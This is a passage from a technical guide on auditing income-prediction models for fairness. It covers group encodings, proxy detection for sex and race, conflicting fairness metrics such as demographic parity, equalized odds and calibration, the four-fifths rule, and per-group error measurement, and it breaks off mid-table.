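Mougan and colleagues distinguish two kinds of bias that encoding can introduce. Reducible bias comes from having too few people in a group, while irreducible bias would remain however many people the survey included.

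Their argument uses a simplified model whose only feature is the encoded group. If 55% of group A and 45% of group B are truly above the cutoff, the most accurate model with a decision threshold of 0.5 places everyone in A above the cutoff and everyone in B below it. The true positive rate is 100% for A and zero for B. This gap is irreducible because more data would not change the 55% and 45% shares.

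Now suppose the training data contain four people from B, and three of them happen to be above the cutoff. The encoded value for B is 0.75, and the model places everyone in B above the cutoff. The gap in true positive rates disappears, but only because of a sampling accident that also makes the model less accurate for B. In another sample, chance could create a gap between two groups with the same true rate. More records from B would correct either error.

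Smoothing makes the encoded value for a small group more stable but not necessarily more accurate, because the group's true rate may be far from the average. "Irreducible" means only that adding more records would not remove the gap. A real income model also uses education, occupation and hours, which can separate high and low earners within each group, so the gap need not be all or nothing.

### What the encoding experiments found

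In their main text, Mougan and colleagues tested the encodings on COMPAS, a criminal-justice dataset, with a defendant's risk category as the label. Their census results are in an appendix. They measured performance by AUC, the probability that a model gives a randomly chosen positive case a higher score than a randomly chosen negative one.

On COMPAS, including ethnicity raised the AUC of the logistic regression, the neural network and the boosted trees, but it also widened the gaps between groups, in some cases about tenfold. With the logistic regression, a moderate amount of noise removed most of the extra gap for a small loss of AUC. More noise reduced AUC further without making the model any fairer, and the loss was greatest for Asian and Native American defendants, who each made up less than 1% of the data. Smoothing helped the logistic regression and the neural network but barely affected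 the boosted trees.

The census test used the 2014 Californian data and a logistic regression, with White people as the reference group. Including race again raised AUC, but by less than on COMPAS, perhaps because race adds little to the prediction of income. The gaps were substantially larger when race was included with one-hot or unregularized target encoding than when it was left out. As the noise increased, the gaps shrank towards the level of the model without race. The appendix presents these results in words and charts rather than numbers, and gives two sizes for the dataset (60,729 people in the text, 177,279 in a table). It is therefore better evidence for the direction of the effects than for their size.

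Kher and colleagues report that adding a one-hot encoded, five-group race and ethnicity variable to boosted trees widened the largest demographic parity gap on the 2018 Californian data from 35.3 to 40.5 points, while accuracy fell from 82.22% to 82.20%. On UCI Adult, adding the two-group version widened the gap from 9.5 to 9.9 points and raised accuracy by 0.02 points. Most of the gap in each dataset was present without the protected attribute, because other features carry information about it.

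Mougan and colleagues conclude that one-hot encoding consistently discriminates more than target encoding, but their results suggest that the difference comes from regularization. Without regularization, target encoding performed about the same as one-hot encoding, as their theory predicts. With the strongest regularization, it often matched a model without the protected attribute. Regularized target encoding can therefore adjust how much a model uses race. In the census task, there is little reason to use race at all, because it improves accuracy so little.

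### Joining two attributes

Analysts sometimes combine two attributes into one feature, with values such as "Black woman" or "White man". In a logistic regression with separate columns for race and sex, the weight for being a woman is the same in every racial group. A combined feature lets that weight differ between groups, which can improve predictions. Boosted trees can learn such combinations from the separate columns.

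Mougan and colleagues tested joining attributes only on COMPAS, where combining ethnicity and marital status produced 46 categories. For a model that used neither attribute, the largest gap in true positive rates was 0.015 between ethnic groups, 0.08 between marital-status groups and 0.16 between the joined groups. Giving the model the joined feature improved AUC but widened the gap further. Regularized target encoding narrowed the gap while keeping some of the AUC improvement.

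Combining attributes can increase both parts of the bias, because the true rates of narrower groups can differ more and each group has fewer members. Some of the rise to 0.16 may also be due to chance, because the largest of many noisy differences tends to be large even if the model treats every group alike.

Groups would also become small quickly in the census task. Nine race codes and two sexes make 18 combinations, and adding the survey's five marital statuses makes 90. Mougan and colleagues' data include 379 people under the American Indian code. Dividing them by sex and marital status would create ten groups averaging about 38 people each, before any were set aside for testing.

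## Finding the features that stand in for sex and race

Deleting the sex column from UCI Adult leaves information about sex in the relationship column, which records each person's place in the household and includes the values "Husband" and "Wife". *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies* (Ceccon, Cornacchia and colleagues, 2025) reports that 48% of the people in the file are married, so this one column reveals the sex of nearly half of them.

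ACSIncome also has a relationship column, but its 2018 version uses a single code for husbands and wives. That code can still carry some information about sex. The column records each person's relationship to a reference person, usually someone who owns or rents the home. If couples name the husband as the reference person more often than the wife, most people with the spouse code will be women.

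A proxy is a feature that carries information about a protected attribute and through which a model can treat groups differently. Several features can also form a proxy together when none of them reveals much alone. Because of proxies, deleting the protected attribute and changing nothing else, a strategy called "fairness through unawareness", usually leaves most of the gap between groups in place. An auditor can look for proxies by retraining the model without the attribute, by predicting the attribute from the remaining features, or by predicting it from the features' contributions to the model's scores.

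### Retraining without the attribute

The simplest test is to train the same algorithm twice on the same people, with and without the protected attribute, and compare the gaps between groups on the same held-out records.

The October 2026 comparison by Kher and colleagues, described in the previous section, was a test of this kind. On the Californian data, deleting race left 87% of the demographic parity gap and did not reduce accuracy. The table compares that result with three others, with the gaps in percentage points.

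| Data and groups compared | Model | Gap without the attribute | Gap with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACSIncome, California, five race and ethnicity groups | Boosted trees | 35.3 | 40.5 |
| ACSIncome, California, women and men, five income classes | Boosted trees | 9.4 | 14.8 |
| UCI Adult, White people and everyone else | Boosted trees | 9.5 | 9.9 |
| UCI Adult, women and men | Neural network | 17 | 16 |

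Place of birth, one of the nine features left in the Californian model, is an obvious candidate for a proxy because people born in Mexico, China or Ohio differ in their racial and ethnic make-up. Even simple models reproduce the gap. A decision tree limited to three levels of yes-or-no questions, with at most seven questions in total, had a gap of 31.8 points without race, and logistic regression had a gap of 36.1.

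The second row comes from a version of the task in which Kher and colleagues divided incomes into five classes, from below $15,000 to $78,000 or more. The gap in this version is half the sum of the absolute differences between women's and men's shares in each predicted class. Deleting the sex feature reduced the gap by more than a third, a much larger effect than deleting race had.

The figures in the last row are from *Learning to Ignore* (Boedi and Grabner, 2021), which trained a small neural network on UCI Adult. The network's gap was slightly wider without the sex column, but this is probably chance, since a baseline network elsewhere in the paper had a gap of 18 points. The contrast between the two files suggests, but does not establish, that UCI Adult's relationship column makes its sex column largely redundant, because the models, the years and the definitions of the gap also differ.

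Deleting the protected attribute can even widen a gap. Kher and colleagues ran the same pair of models, one with the protected attribute and one without, on a bank's marketing records, where the attribute was marital status, and on credit card defaults, where it was sex. In both cases the gap was 0.2 to 0.3 points narrower in the model that included the attribute.

Retraining shows the effect of deletion, but it doesn't identify the features behind the remaining gap. It also doesn't show that the remaining gap is unfair, since different base rates alone can produce one.

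### Predicting the group from the other features

An auditor can measure how much information about a group remains in the other features by training a classifier to predict the protected attribute from them, leaving out the income label. The auditor then calculates the classifier's AUC on held-out people. An AUC of 0.5 means the classifier tells the groups apart no better than chance, and an AUC of 1 means it separates them completely. Ceccon and colleagues call this AUC the proxy factor. Because the classifier uses the features jointly, it can detect combinations that a list of single correlations would miss.

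Their experiments also suggest a way to find the features responsible. To weaken the proxies in a dataset, they removed the feature most strongly associated with the protected attribute, then the next strongest, and so on. An auditor can do the same, recording the proxy factor and the income model's accuracy and gap after each removal. The changes show how much information about the group each feature supplied and how removing it affected the model's accuracy and gap.

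Strong proxies matter most when the labels are wrong. Ceccon and colleagues damaged the training data of seven datasets, including UCI Adult, and tested the resulting models on undamaged data. They removed members of the disadvantaged group, changed some of that group's positive labels to negative, and varied the strength of the proxies. Missing group members did less harm than researchers commonly assume, but false labels combined with proxies could do far more. Proxies probably let a model concentrate the label error on the group. If the file wrongly places many high-earning women below the income cutoff, a model without any information about sex can only spread the error over everyone with similar features, but a model with a strong proxy can learn to lower women's scores in particular. The survey tends to understate the earnings of wives who earn more than their husbands, which is the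 same kind of label error but much milder than those in the experiments.

The same test works on a neural network's internal representation, the intermediate numbers that the network computes from a person's features and uses to predict income. Boedi and Grabner trained a network to predict income without the sex column, froze everything except its last layer, and retrained that layer to predict sex. The retrained network correctly classified 86% of the men but only 25% of the women, an average of 55.5%, compared with 50% for guessing. When the inputs included the sex column, the figures were 84% and 46%.

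This looks like weak recovery, but the network's own income predictions show that more information was there. If p<sub>m</sub> and p<sub>w</sub> are the selection rates of men and women, someone who guesses "man" for everybody predicted above the cutoff and "woman" for everybody else is right about a share p<sub>m</sub> of the men and 1 − p<sub>w</sub> of the women. The average of the two is

(1 + p<sub>m</sub> − p<sub>w</sub>) / 2,

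which depends only on the demographic parity gap. With Boedi and Grabner's gap of 17 points it comes to 58.5%, better than the retrained layer managed. The layer probably fell short because about two-thirds of the people in the file are men, so training for overall accuracy rewards a model that answers "man" when in doubt. AUC is a better measure here, since it depends neither on the sizes of the groups nor on a single decision threshold.

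The formula also links this test to the previous one. If a model has a demographic parity gap, its predictions reveal something about group membership, whatever columns the auditor has deleted. The reverse doesn't hold, because the remaining features may predict sex very well even if the income model doesn't use that information.

### Predicting the group from the model's attributions

Mougan, State and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond Demographic Parity*, designed a test that leaves out information the income model ignores. It uses Shapley values, which divide the difference between a person's score and the average score among the features. A feature's Shapley value is the average change in the person's score when that feature is revealed, taken over every order in which the features could be revealed.

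In a linear model with independent features, a feature's Shapley value is its weight multiplied by the difference between the person's value and the average. If each weekly working hour adds 0.01 to the score and the average is 38 hours, a person who works 48 hours has a Shapley value of 0.10 for hours.

The test, which they call the Equal Treatment Inspector, has three steps:

1. Train the income model on a third of the data.
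2. Calculate the Shapley values of the people in another third, leave out any that belong to the protected attribute itself, and train a second model, the inspector, to predict each person's group from the rest.
3. Calculate the inspector's AUC on the final third, and test whether it is significantly above 0.5.

On ACSIncome, with boosted trees as the income model and logistic regression as the inspector, the AUC for pairs of racial groups ranged from 0.598 for Black and mixed-race people to 0.795 for Asian people and those coded as "other", many of whom are Hispanic. It was 0.62 for White and Black people, so the inspector would correctly rank a randomly chosen White person and Black person 62% of the time. When the groups were random, the AUC was 0.501.

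A simulation shows the advantage of predicting the group from Shapley values instead of the raw features. Mougan and colleagues generated 10,000 records with three features, one of which was correlated with the protected attribute. When that feature had no effect on the label, an inspector trained on the raw features still gave a false alarm, while one trained on the Shapley values scored close to 0.5, the level of chance. When the feature did affect the label, the inspector trained on the Shapley values detected the effect.

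The test can also find differences that don't appear in the demographic parity gap. Suppose that, on average, education raises women's scores and working hours lower them by the same amount, while the opposite holds for men. The two effects can cancel exactly, so that women's and men's scores have the same distribution, but the Shapley values for education and hours would still distinguish the groups. If the Shapley values are independent of the group, however, the scores must be too, because each score is the sum of its Shapley values plus a constant.

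A high AUC shows that the model uses something that differs between the groups, which may or may not be objectionable. Ferrara (2026), in *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness*, a thesis by one of the test's designers, says that better-than-chance prediction proves that the model treats groups differently, but that is true only in a broad sense of "treats". A model that gives everyone the same credit for a degree will have different Shapley values for two groups if one has more graduates, and the inspector will detect this difference.

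The AUC is also a poor guide to the size of the effect. If a linear income model gives a proxy only a tiny weight, the proxy's Shapley values are tiny too, but a linear inspector can compensate with a large coefficient, so in principle the AUC is the same as it would be for a large weight. A low AUC isn't conclusive either, because it may reflect a weak inspector. For the same boosted-tree income model, Mougan and colleagues obtained AUCs from 0.634 with a decision tree as the inspector to 0.821 with logistic regression.

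Identifying the features responsible is harder still. Mougan and colleagues single out education as a highly discriminatory proxy for race and find working hours less relevant. But in a separate comparison of White people and the "other" group that used only linear models, the inspector's coefficient was 0.58 for class of worker, 0.35 for marital status and only −0.007 for education. The compensation just described may explain part of this conflict. Halving a feature's weight in the income model doubles its coefficient in the inspector, so a feature that strongly affects the predictions, as education plausibly does, can have a small coefficient. The coefficients are therefore not a reliable ranking of proxies.

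### Correlation and use

*Use Privacy in Data-Driven Systems* (Datta, Fredrikson and colleagues, 2017) says that a model makes proxy use of a protected attribute if the result of some intermediate calculation inside it is strongly associated with the attribute and also influences the model's output. Association and influence are each measured on a scale from 0 to 1. Influence is the probability that the output changes when one person's result for the calculation is replaced with that of another, randomly chosen person.

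Under this definition, a column is harmless if it correlates with sex but has no effect on the predictions, or if it affects the predictions but is unrelated to sex. The definition also covers deliberate concealment. One of their examples is a retailer that infers pregnancy from shopping records and advertises baby products to those customers, but hides this by sending the same advertisements to other customers who are unlikely to look at them. The retailer's system still infers pregnancy, even though its final decisions are no longer associated with it.

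To try the method on UCI Adult, Datta and colleagues imagined a financial company that wants to find high-income customers without basing its choice on marital status. They trained a decision tree on the features other than marital status. Their program searched every part of the tree and found a strong proxy that used the relationship column, which they describe as essentially a finer-grained version of marital status.

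They then deleted the relationship column and retrained. The new tree's predictions had little association with marital status overall, but one part of the tree combined an age of 31 or less, one of the two sex codes, and a capital loss of at most $1,882.50. This combination was a fairly strong proxy for marital status, with association and influence both around 0.1. The retrained tree had replaced the deleted column with a combination of others, including sex. Someone reviewing the columns one at a time would be unlikely to suspect that capital losses could be part of a proxy for marital status.

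Deleting all three features would have hurt accuracy, so Datta and colleagues changed the tree instead. Their repair program replaces all or part of the calculation that acts as a proxy with a constant, choosing the replacement that reduces accuracy the least. This left most of the tree unchanged.

The method needs full access to the model, and it works best on models with a readable structure. For a logistic regression, the search grows exponentially with the number of features because the terms can be grouped in so many ways. The method can also miss a proxy made up of many calculations that each have little influence.

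### When a proxy is also a good predictor

No calculation can settle whether a proxy is acceptable, so Datta and colleagues leave that decision to a person. In one of their other case studies, a model that predicts which students will struggle, short study time was a proxy for alcohol use, but they considered it reasonable to use because it bears directly on grades. In another, a model for targeting credit card advertisements, they thought using the number of children in a family might be inappropriate.

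Hours and occupation raise the same problem in the census task, since both differ between women and men and both help determine what people earn. It is useful to check whether a feature still predicts income among women alone and among men alone. This check reflects a US Federal Reserve definition, cited in *Now You See Me Now You Don't* (Sharma, 2026), under which a feature is a proxy only if it predicts the outcome solely through its association with the group. Working hours would not qualify, since people of either sex who work longer tend to earn more in a year. But the check can't show whether women's shorter hours or lower-paid occupations result from unequal treatment.

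The case for keeping UCI Adult's relationship column is weaker. The file already has a column for marital status, so for married people "Husband" and "Wife" mainly add their sex. Some of the column's predictive power may also be an artefact of joint tax filing, if the label counts wives' income as their husbands'. A researcher who deletes the sex column should normally delete this one too, or merge "Husband" and "Wife" into "spouse".

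The main argument for removing other features is that a model can't misuse a column it doesn't have. Removal is also easy to explain and verify. According to Sharma, US law distinguishes disparate treatment, which includes basing decisions on a protected attribute or its proxies, from disparate impact, in which a neutral process produces unequal outcomes. Lenders worried about disparate treatment sort their variables into green, yellow and red lists and commonly drop those they judge to be proxies.

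The arguments against removal are mostly practical. Retraining can produce new proxies, as it did for Datta and colleagues, and the gap may hardly change. Accuracy may also fall. Sharma found that education was a proxy for membership of the "some other race" group in the Californian ACSIncome data, and that dropping it lowered the income model's AUC from 0.896 to 0.887. The loss is small, probably because occupation and other columns contain much of the same information as education, which may include its information about race.

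Removing these features can also make predictions worse for a particular group. Suppose equal numbers of men and women have the same occupation, education and hours, and 60% of these men but only 40% of these women are above the income cutoff. A model without sex or any proxy for it must give them all a score of 0.5, which is too low for the men and too high for the women. Whether this is a defect depends on how the score is used. An overestimate helps a woman applying for a loan but hurts her if she is applying for income support. *Is invariance all you need for algorithmic fairness?* (2026), which includes experiments on UCI Adult, also argues that removing demographic information can create new bias.

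Sharma proposes adjusting a proxy instead of dropping it. The first step is to find the value, or range of values, of a feature at which members of a group are most concentrated. The feature counts as a proxy if their share there reaches a threshold T, which depends on the group's share of the population, π, and on a strength of evidence, B:

T = Bπ / (1 − π + Bπ).

B is how many times more common a feature's value is in the group than among everyone else. In Kher and colleagues' Californian test data, 4.2% of people are Black and 42.5% are White. If an auditor sets B at 10, a feature is a proxy for being Black when at least 30% of the people with some value of it are Black. The threshold for being White is 88%. A fixed threshold of 95% would almost never detect a proxy for a small group. Because the test uses the most revealing value, one unusual level of education is enough to mark the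 whole column as a proxy.

The second step adds a correction to each person's value of the feature. A separate model calculates the correction from the person's other features, and it is trained to balance reducing the highest concentration of the group against keeping the corrections small. Training requires data on group membership, but using the finished model doesn't. In Sharma's experiments, adjusting the features gave better predictions of the outcome than removing them. Sharma works at Upstart, which has lending partners and a commercial interest in keeping features that predict well.

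The adjustment deals with one feature at a time, so several features that look harmless individually can still reveal the group in combination. After correcting education, an auditor of the Californian model would still have to test whether occupation, place of birth and household relationship jointly predict race.

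## Choosing the fairness metrics

After checking for proxies, an auditor has to compare the model's decisions between groups. A fairness metric does this with a single rate, such as the share of each group that the model places above the income cutoff. Several metrics are common, and the same predictions can be fair by one and unfair by another, so the auditor has to decide which complaint the audit should address.

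In UCI Adult, 30% of men and 11% of women are above the income cutoff. At these base rates, 300 of 1,000 men and 110 of 1,000 women would be above it. Suppose a model has a true positive rate of 60% and a false positive rate of 10% in both groups.

| | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| True positives | 180 | 66 |
| False negatives | 120 | 44 |
| False positives | 70 | 89 |
| True negatives | 630 | 801 |
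| Selected (placed above the cutoff) | 250 | 155 |
| Accuracy | 81% | 86.7% |

Accuracy is higher for women only because so few of them are above the cutoff, and predicting "below" for every woman would be more accurate than the model. Ding and colleagues' logistic regression on UCI Adult had the same pattern, with 92.7% accuracy for women and 85% overall.

### The complaint behind each metric

| Metric | What the auditor compares | Complaint | Men and women in the example |
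|---|---|---|---|
| Demographic parity gap | Selection rates, by subtraction | "The model selects too few of us." | 25% − 15.5% = 9.5 points |
| Demographic parity ratio | Selection rates, by division | The same | 15.5 / 25 = 0.62 |
| Equal opportunity | True positive rates, TP / (TP + FN) | "I earn enough, but the model misses people like me more often." | 60% and 60% |
| Equalized odds | True positive rates and false positive rates, FP / (FP + TN) | As above, or "It mistakes our low earners for high earners more often." | 60% and 60%; 10% and 10% |
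| Precision parity | Precision, TP / (TP + FP) | "A positive prediction is less reliable for us." | 72% and 43% |
| Calibration within groups | The score s and the true share above the cutoff among people with that score | "My score doesn't mean what yours means." | Depends on the scores |

Demographic parity ignores the labels. Even a perfect model would have a 19-point gap here, so achieving parity requires predictions that depart from the recorded incomes. That can be reasonable if the incomes are wrong or reflect unfair treatment. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, considers parity well suited to hiring and admissions, where law or policy may call for equal proportions.

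Hardt, Price and Srebro introduced equalized odds. According to *Equalizing Financial Impact in Supervised Learning* (2018), they wanted a criterion that a perfect model could satisfy even when base rates differ. Equal opportunity is a looser version that drops the requirement on false positives.

Calibration applies to scores, so suppose the model gives the same score to everyone it selects. Of those 405 people, 246 are above the cutoff, so a score of 0.61 is right for them as a whole. But it is too low for the men, 72% of whom are above the cutoff, and too high for the women, 43% of whom are. A loan officer who knew this would have a reason to interpret the same score differently for a man and a woman. In *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016) use this incentive to explain why calibration counts as a form of fairness.

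Chouldechova's definition of calibration is weaker than the one used by Kleinberg and colleagues. It requires only that a given score correspond to the same true share in both groups. If half of the men and half of the women with a score of 0.6 were above the income cutoff, the score would meet Chouldechova's definition but not the stronger one.

Calibrated scores can still give unequal precision across groups. If half of the selected men score 0.9 and half 0.6, while every selected woman scores 0.6, precision is 75% for the men and 60% for the women.

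### The four-fifths convention

Auditors often compare the demographic parity ratio with 0.8, a threshold from US employment regulation. Several federal agencies, including the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC) and the Department of Justice, adopted the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures on August 25, 1978, according to EEOC's *Questions & Answers*. Under the guidelines, as printed in EEOC (2024), a group's selection rate is generally evidence of adverse impact if it is below four-fifths of the highest group's rate. The employer then usually has to show that the selection procedure is valid, for instance that a test predicts job performance.

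The four-fifths convention was always a rule of thumb. A smaller difference can count as adverse impact if it is both statistically and practically significant, and a larger one may not count if it is based on small numbers. If a firm selects 5 of 20 men and 3 of 20 women, the ratio is 0.6, but selecting one more woman would raise it to 0.8. The EEOC has also sent a proposal to rescind the guidelines to the White House for review, according to Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance*.

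The ratio of 0.62 in the example is below four-fifths, but a perfect model's ratio would be even lower, at 110/300, or 0.37. The ratio also depends on which prediction counts as favourable. If people predicted to be below the cutoff qualify for a benefit, the rates to compare are 75% for men and 84.5% for women. The ratio is then 0.89, which passes, although the predictions are the same and the gap is still 9.5 points.

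### Why the criteria conflict

The example's model satisfies equalized odds but fails demographic parity, precision parity and calibration. This follows from the unequal base rates.

If a group has base rate p, its selection rate is

p × TPR + (1 − p) × FPR,

where TPR and FPR are the true and false positive rates. When these are the same for men and women, the demographic parity gap is the difference in base rates multiplied by (TPR − FPR), here 0.19 × 0.5 = 0.095. With unequal base rates, the gap disappears only if TPR equals FPR, which makes the model no better than a lottery. As a model that satisfies equalized odds improves, its gap grows towards 19 points.

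Precision is the share of selected people who are true positives:

precision = p × TPR / (p × TPR + (1 − p) × FPR).

Dividing precision by 1 − precision separates the base rate from the error rates:

precision / (1 − precision) = [p / (1 − p)] × [TPR / FPR].

Chouldechova gives the same relation, rearranged to isolate the false positive rate. Under equalized odds, the last factor is the same for both groups, 6 in the example, so different base rates produce different precision. For men, the right-hand side is 0.30/0.70 × 6 = 2.57, so precision is 72%. For women, it is 0.11/0.89 × 6 = 0.74, so precision is 43%.

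To raise women's precision to 72% with the same true positive rate, the model would need a false positive rate of 2.9% for women, compared with 10% for men. It would then select about 92 women instead of 155, and the demographic parity ratio would fall from 0.62 to 0.37.

The one exception is a model that makes no false positives, which has a precision of 100% in both groups however many high earners it misses. Requiring calibration rules out this exception. If such a model found 60% of the high earners in each group, 14.6% of the men it placed below the cutoff would actually be above it, but only 4.7% of the women, so a single score for everyone placed below the cutoff would be wrong for at least one group.

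Kleinberg and colleagues proved the general result for scores. They replaced equal error rates with two "balance" conditions: people truly above the cutoff should have the same average score in both groups, and so should people at or below it. Call these averages a and b. If the scores are calibrated within a group, the group's average score equals its base rate, so

p × a + (1 − p) × b = p, which rearranges to p × (1 − a) = (1 − p) × b.

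For men this means 0.30 × (1 − a) = 0.70 × b, and for women 0.11 × (1 − a) = 0.89 × b. The same a and b can satisfy both equations only if a is 1 and b is 0, which is perfect prediction. Even approximately, the conditions can hold only when prediction is nearly perfect or the base rates are nearly equal. The theorem applies to any way of assigning scores, including human judgement.

A second model for the same 2,000 people satisfies calibration instead. It gives a score of 0.55 to 500 men and 120 women and a score of 0.05 to everyone else, with a decision threshold of 0.5. Among people with the higher score, 275 men and 66 women have incomes above the cutoff, which is 55% of each sex. Among those with the lower score, 25 men and 44 women do, which is 5% of each sex.

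| | First model, men | First model, women | Calibrated model, men | Calibrated model, women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True positive rate | 60% | 60% | 92% | 60% |
| False positive rate | 10% | 10% | 32% | 6% |
| Precision | 72% | 43% | 55% | 55% |
| Selection rate | 25% | 15.5% | 50% | 12% |

Both models find 66 of the 110 high-earning women. The calibrated model fails equal opportunity because it finds far more of the high-earning men.

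The same arithmetic explains a public dispute over COMPAS, a tool that rates criminal defendants' risk of reoffending. In 2016, ProPublica reported that among defendants who did not reoffend, Black defendants were nearly twice as likely as White defendants to be rated high-risk. Northpointe, which developed COMPAS, answered that the rating was equally reliable for both groups. Chouldechova examined 6,150 defendants and confirmed both claims. Recorded reoffending rates were 51% for Black defendants and 39% for White defendants, so a tool with equal precision had to have unequal error rates.

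### Matching the metric to the use

A prediction of high income can help or harm a person, depending on how it is used. Chouldechova points out that the same is true of risk scores, since a high-risk rating can bring a harsher penalty in one programme and extra support in another.

In credit decisions, a false low-income prediction can lead a lender to deny someone a loan, so the true positive rate is the natural first metric. If the income cutoff were the only test, the first model would miss 40% of creditworthy men and 40% of creditworthy women. A false high-income prediction can also hurt a borrower who takes on too large a loan. An auditor concerned about both errors should use equalized odds.

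For a means-tested benefit, the harmful error is a false prediction of high income. The false positive rate is then the share of eligible people whom the model would wrongly exclude. Under Chouldechova's formula for penalties, the difference in average loss between two groups is the penalty multiplied by the difference in their false positive rates. If the benefit is worth $300 a month, the first model costs eligible men and women an average of $30 a month each. The calibrated model costs eligible men an average of about $96 and eligible women about $18.

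Precision matters to the people the agency refuses. Under the first model, the false positive rates are the same for women and men, but 57% of the refused women would be eligible, compared with 28% of the refused men. If everyone refused appealed and every appeal were decided correctly, women would win about twice as often as men.

The selection rate may be the most relevant metric when an organisation rations something that doesn't depend on true income, such as invitations to a training course. Calibration is most important when a person will read the score and make the decision, because they need to know what a score of 0.6 means.

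### Predicted dollar amounts

A model that predicts income in dollars has no selection rate until someone picks a cutoff. For such a model, demographic parity requires the whole distribution of predictions to be the same in each group, which would equalize selection rates at every cutoff. Exact equality is strict, so *Fair Regression under Approximate Demographic Parity* (Wang, Zhang and Wong, October 2026) allows the distributions to differ by up to a chosen tolerance.

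Wasserstein distances compare two groups' predicted incomes rank by rank. Suppose a model predicts incomes of $40,000, $60,000 and $110,000 for three men, and $30,000, $50,000 and $70,000 for three women. The gaps at the three ranks are $10,000, $10,000 and $40,000. Different versions of the distance summarize these gaps by their average ($20,000), by their root mean square (about $24,500), which gives large gaps more weight, or by the largest gap ($40,000). The average version equals the size of the demographic parity gap added up over all possible dollar cutoffs, so it extends the single-cutoff metric.

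The choice of summary determines where a correction falls. For two groups, Wang and colleagues derived the adjustment that meets the tolerance with the smallest squared change to the predictions. The table shows the gaps that remain in the example when the tolerance is half the original distance.

| Distance that the auditor halves | Lowest rank | Middle rank | Highest rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average gap | $0 | $0 | $30,000 |
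| Root mean square gap | $5,000 | $5,000 | $20,000 |
| Largest gap | $10,000 | $10,000 | $20,000 |

An auditor who cares most about people with low predicted incomes might prefer a limit on the average gap, because it completely closes the small gaps in that group. A limit on the largest gap reduces only the gaps at high predicted incomes.

Wang and colleagues tested the approach on 207,019 Californian adults from the 2018 American Community Survey. Their boosted-tree model predicted the logarithm of income from nine features, without race. The average gap between White adults and everyone else was 0.187 on the log scale, or about 20% in predicted income at a typical rank. Aiming for exact parity removed more than 90% of the gap on held-out people and reduced R² by only 0.008 from 0.582 (R² is the share of variation in log income that the predictions account for). Aiming to halve the gap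 avoided about 61% of that reduction in R².

The small loss in performance is encouraging, but it was measured on one random split of unweighted data from one state. Although the income model doesn't use race as a feature, the adjustment needs each person's race because it ranks people within their own group. These results don't show whether a lender could lawfully use the adjustment.

Equal distributions don't guarantee equally good predictions. In Osei's Californian data, the mean incomes of White and Black people differ by about $19,000. If a model's average prediction were the same for both groups, that average would be wrong by at least $9,500 for one of them. An auditor should therefore also compare each group's average error, which shows whether the model overestimates the group's income, and the average size of its errors. Wang and colleagues mention an earlier criterion by Agarwal,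 Dudík and Wu that limits the prediction loss within each group. The counterpart of calibration requires people with a predicted income of $60,000 to earn that much on average, whichever group they belong to.

### Many overlapping groups

With more than two groups, an auditor has to decide which pairs to compare. In a second Californian test, Wang and colleagues compared White, Black and Asian adults and found that the largest gap was between Black and Asian adults at every tolerance. White people were an obvious reference group, since they made up about three-quarters of the sample used to fit the adjustment, but comparing each group only with them would have missed this gap. The four-fifths convention avoids this problem by using the group with the highest selection rate as the reference.

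A model can satisfy parity for each attribute separately and still have gaps between combinations of attributes, such as race and sex. Suppose there are equal numbers of White men, White women, Black men and Black women, and a model selects 40% of the White men, 20% of the White women, 20% of the Black men and 40% of the Black women. The selection rate is 30% for men, women, White people and Black people, but White men and Black women are selected at twice the rate of White women and Black men.

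The 18 combinations of race code and sex give 153 pairs to compare, so chance alone can produce a large gap in selection rates. If every group had 50 members and the same true selection rate of 30%, the largest gap would average about 24 percentage points because of sampling error. With 5,000 members in each group, it would average about 2.4 points. The largest gap is therefore meaningful only when compared with the gap that chance would produce in groups of the same sizes.

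Weighting each gap by group size reduces the noise, but it also means that a large gap for a small group has little effect on the result. Reporting both the weighted and unweighted figures is safer. Calibration is easier than parity to extend to overlapping groups, because a score can be right on average for women, for Black people and for Black women at the same time.

### Objections to group metrics

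Most of these metrics treat the recorded label as correct. Suppose 20 of the 89 women who count as false positives are wives whose incomes the survey understated. With correct labels, the first model's true positive rate for women would rise from 60% to 66%, and its precision from 43% to 55%. Part of the apparent unfairness would then come from errors in the data, and equalized odds would no longer hold. Demographic parity doesn't depend on the labels, so it is worth reporting alongside the others. An auditor can also recalculate the metrics under plausible amounts of label error.

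A model can also satisfy a fairness metric while being useless or harmful. Selecting 250 men with the model and 250 women at random achieves demographic parity, but only about 28 of those women would earn more than the income cutoff. Tossing a coin for everybody satisfies equalized odds. Giving every man a score of 0.30 and every woman 0.11 satisfies calibration, but a decision threshold of 0.2 would then select all the men and none of the women. These cases are good reasons not to optimize a single metric, but weaker reasons to stop measuring, since each failure is obvious once the auditor reports the underlying rates for each group.

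Critics of equalized odds argue that it can penalize a model for treating people consistently. The calibrated model applies the same threshold to everyone, and a score of 0.55 means a 55% chance of high income for both men and women. In the critics' view, its error rates differ only because the base rates do. But the model still misses 40% of high-earning women, compared with 8% of high-earning men, and scores that are accurate on average don't help the women it misses.

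Error rates can also differ because the data contain little useful information about one group. According to *On (assessing) the fairness of risk score models* (2023), groups whose outcomes are harder to predict tend to get less extreme scores, so selecting people by score is likely to under-represent them. If two groups both had a base rate of 30%, but the features barely predicted income in one of them, nearly everyone in that group would score about 0.3 and fall below a threshold of 0.5. Better features might narrow this gap but would not remove one caused by different base rates.

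Group averages can also conceal unfairness to individuals, such as a woman who scores lower than a man with the same job, hours and education. Chouldechova notes that an auditor can apply any of the criteria among people who share such characteristics. Deciding which characteristics to hold equal is difficult, since some may themselves result from discrimination.

The broadest objection is that fairness is an ethical idea and no statistic can certify it. Chouldechova agrees, and Kleinberg and colleagues conclude that, outside the special cases, any set of scores is open to reasonable criticism for bias. People can therefore mislead by reporting only the metric that suits them. The seller of the first model could advertise that it satisfies equalized odds, while an opponent could publish the ratio of 0.62, and both claims would be true. Choosing the metric for a stated use before seeing the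 results makes such selective reporting harder. So does publishing each group's counts of true and false positives and negatives, from which anyone can calculate all of the metrics for yes-or-no decisions.

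## Measuring errors by group

Classifiers trained on UCI Adult seem to work best for women and Black people when judged by accuracy alone, mainly because so few people in these groups have incomes above the cutoff. The table compares the logistic regression that Ding and colleagues trained with always predicting "below".

| | Everyone | Black people | Women |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of logistic regression | 85% | 91.4% | 92.7% |
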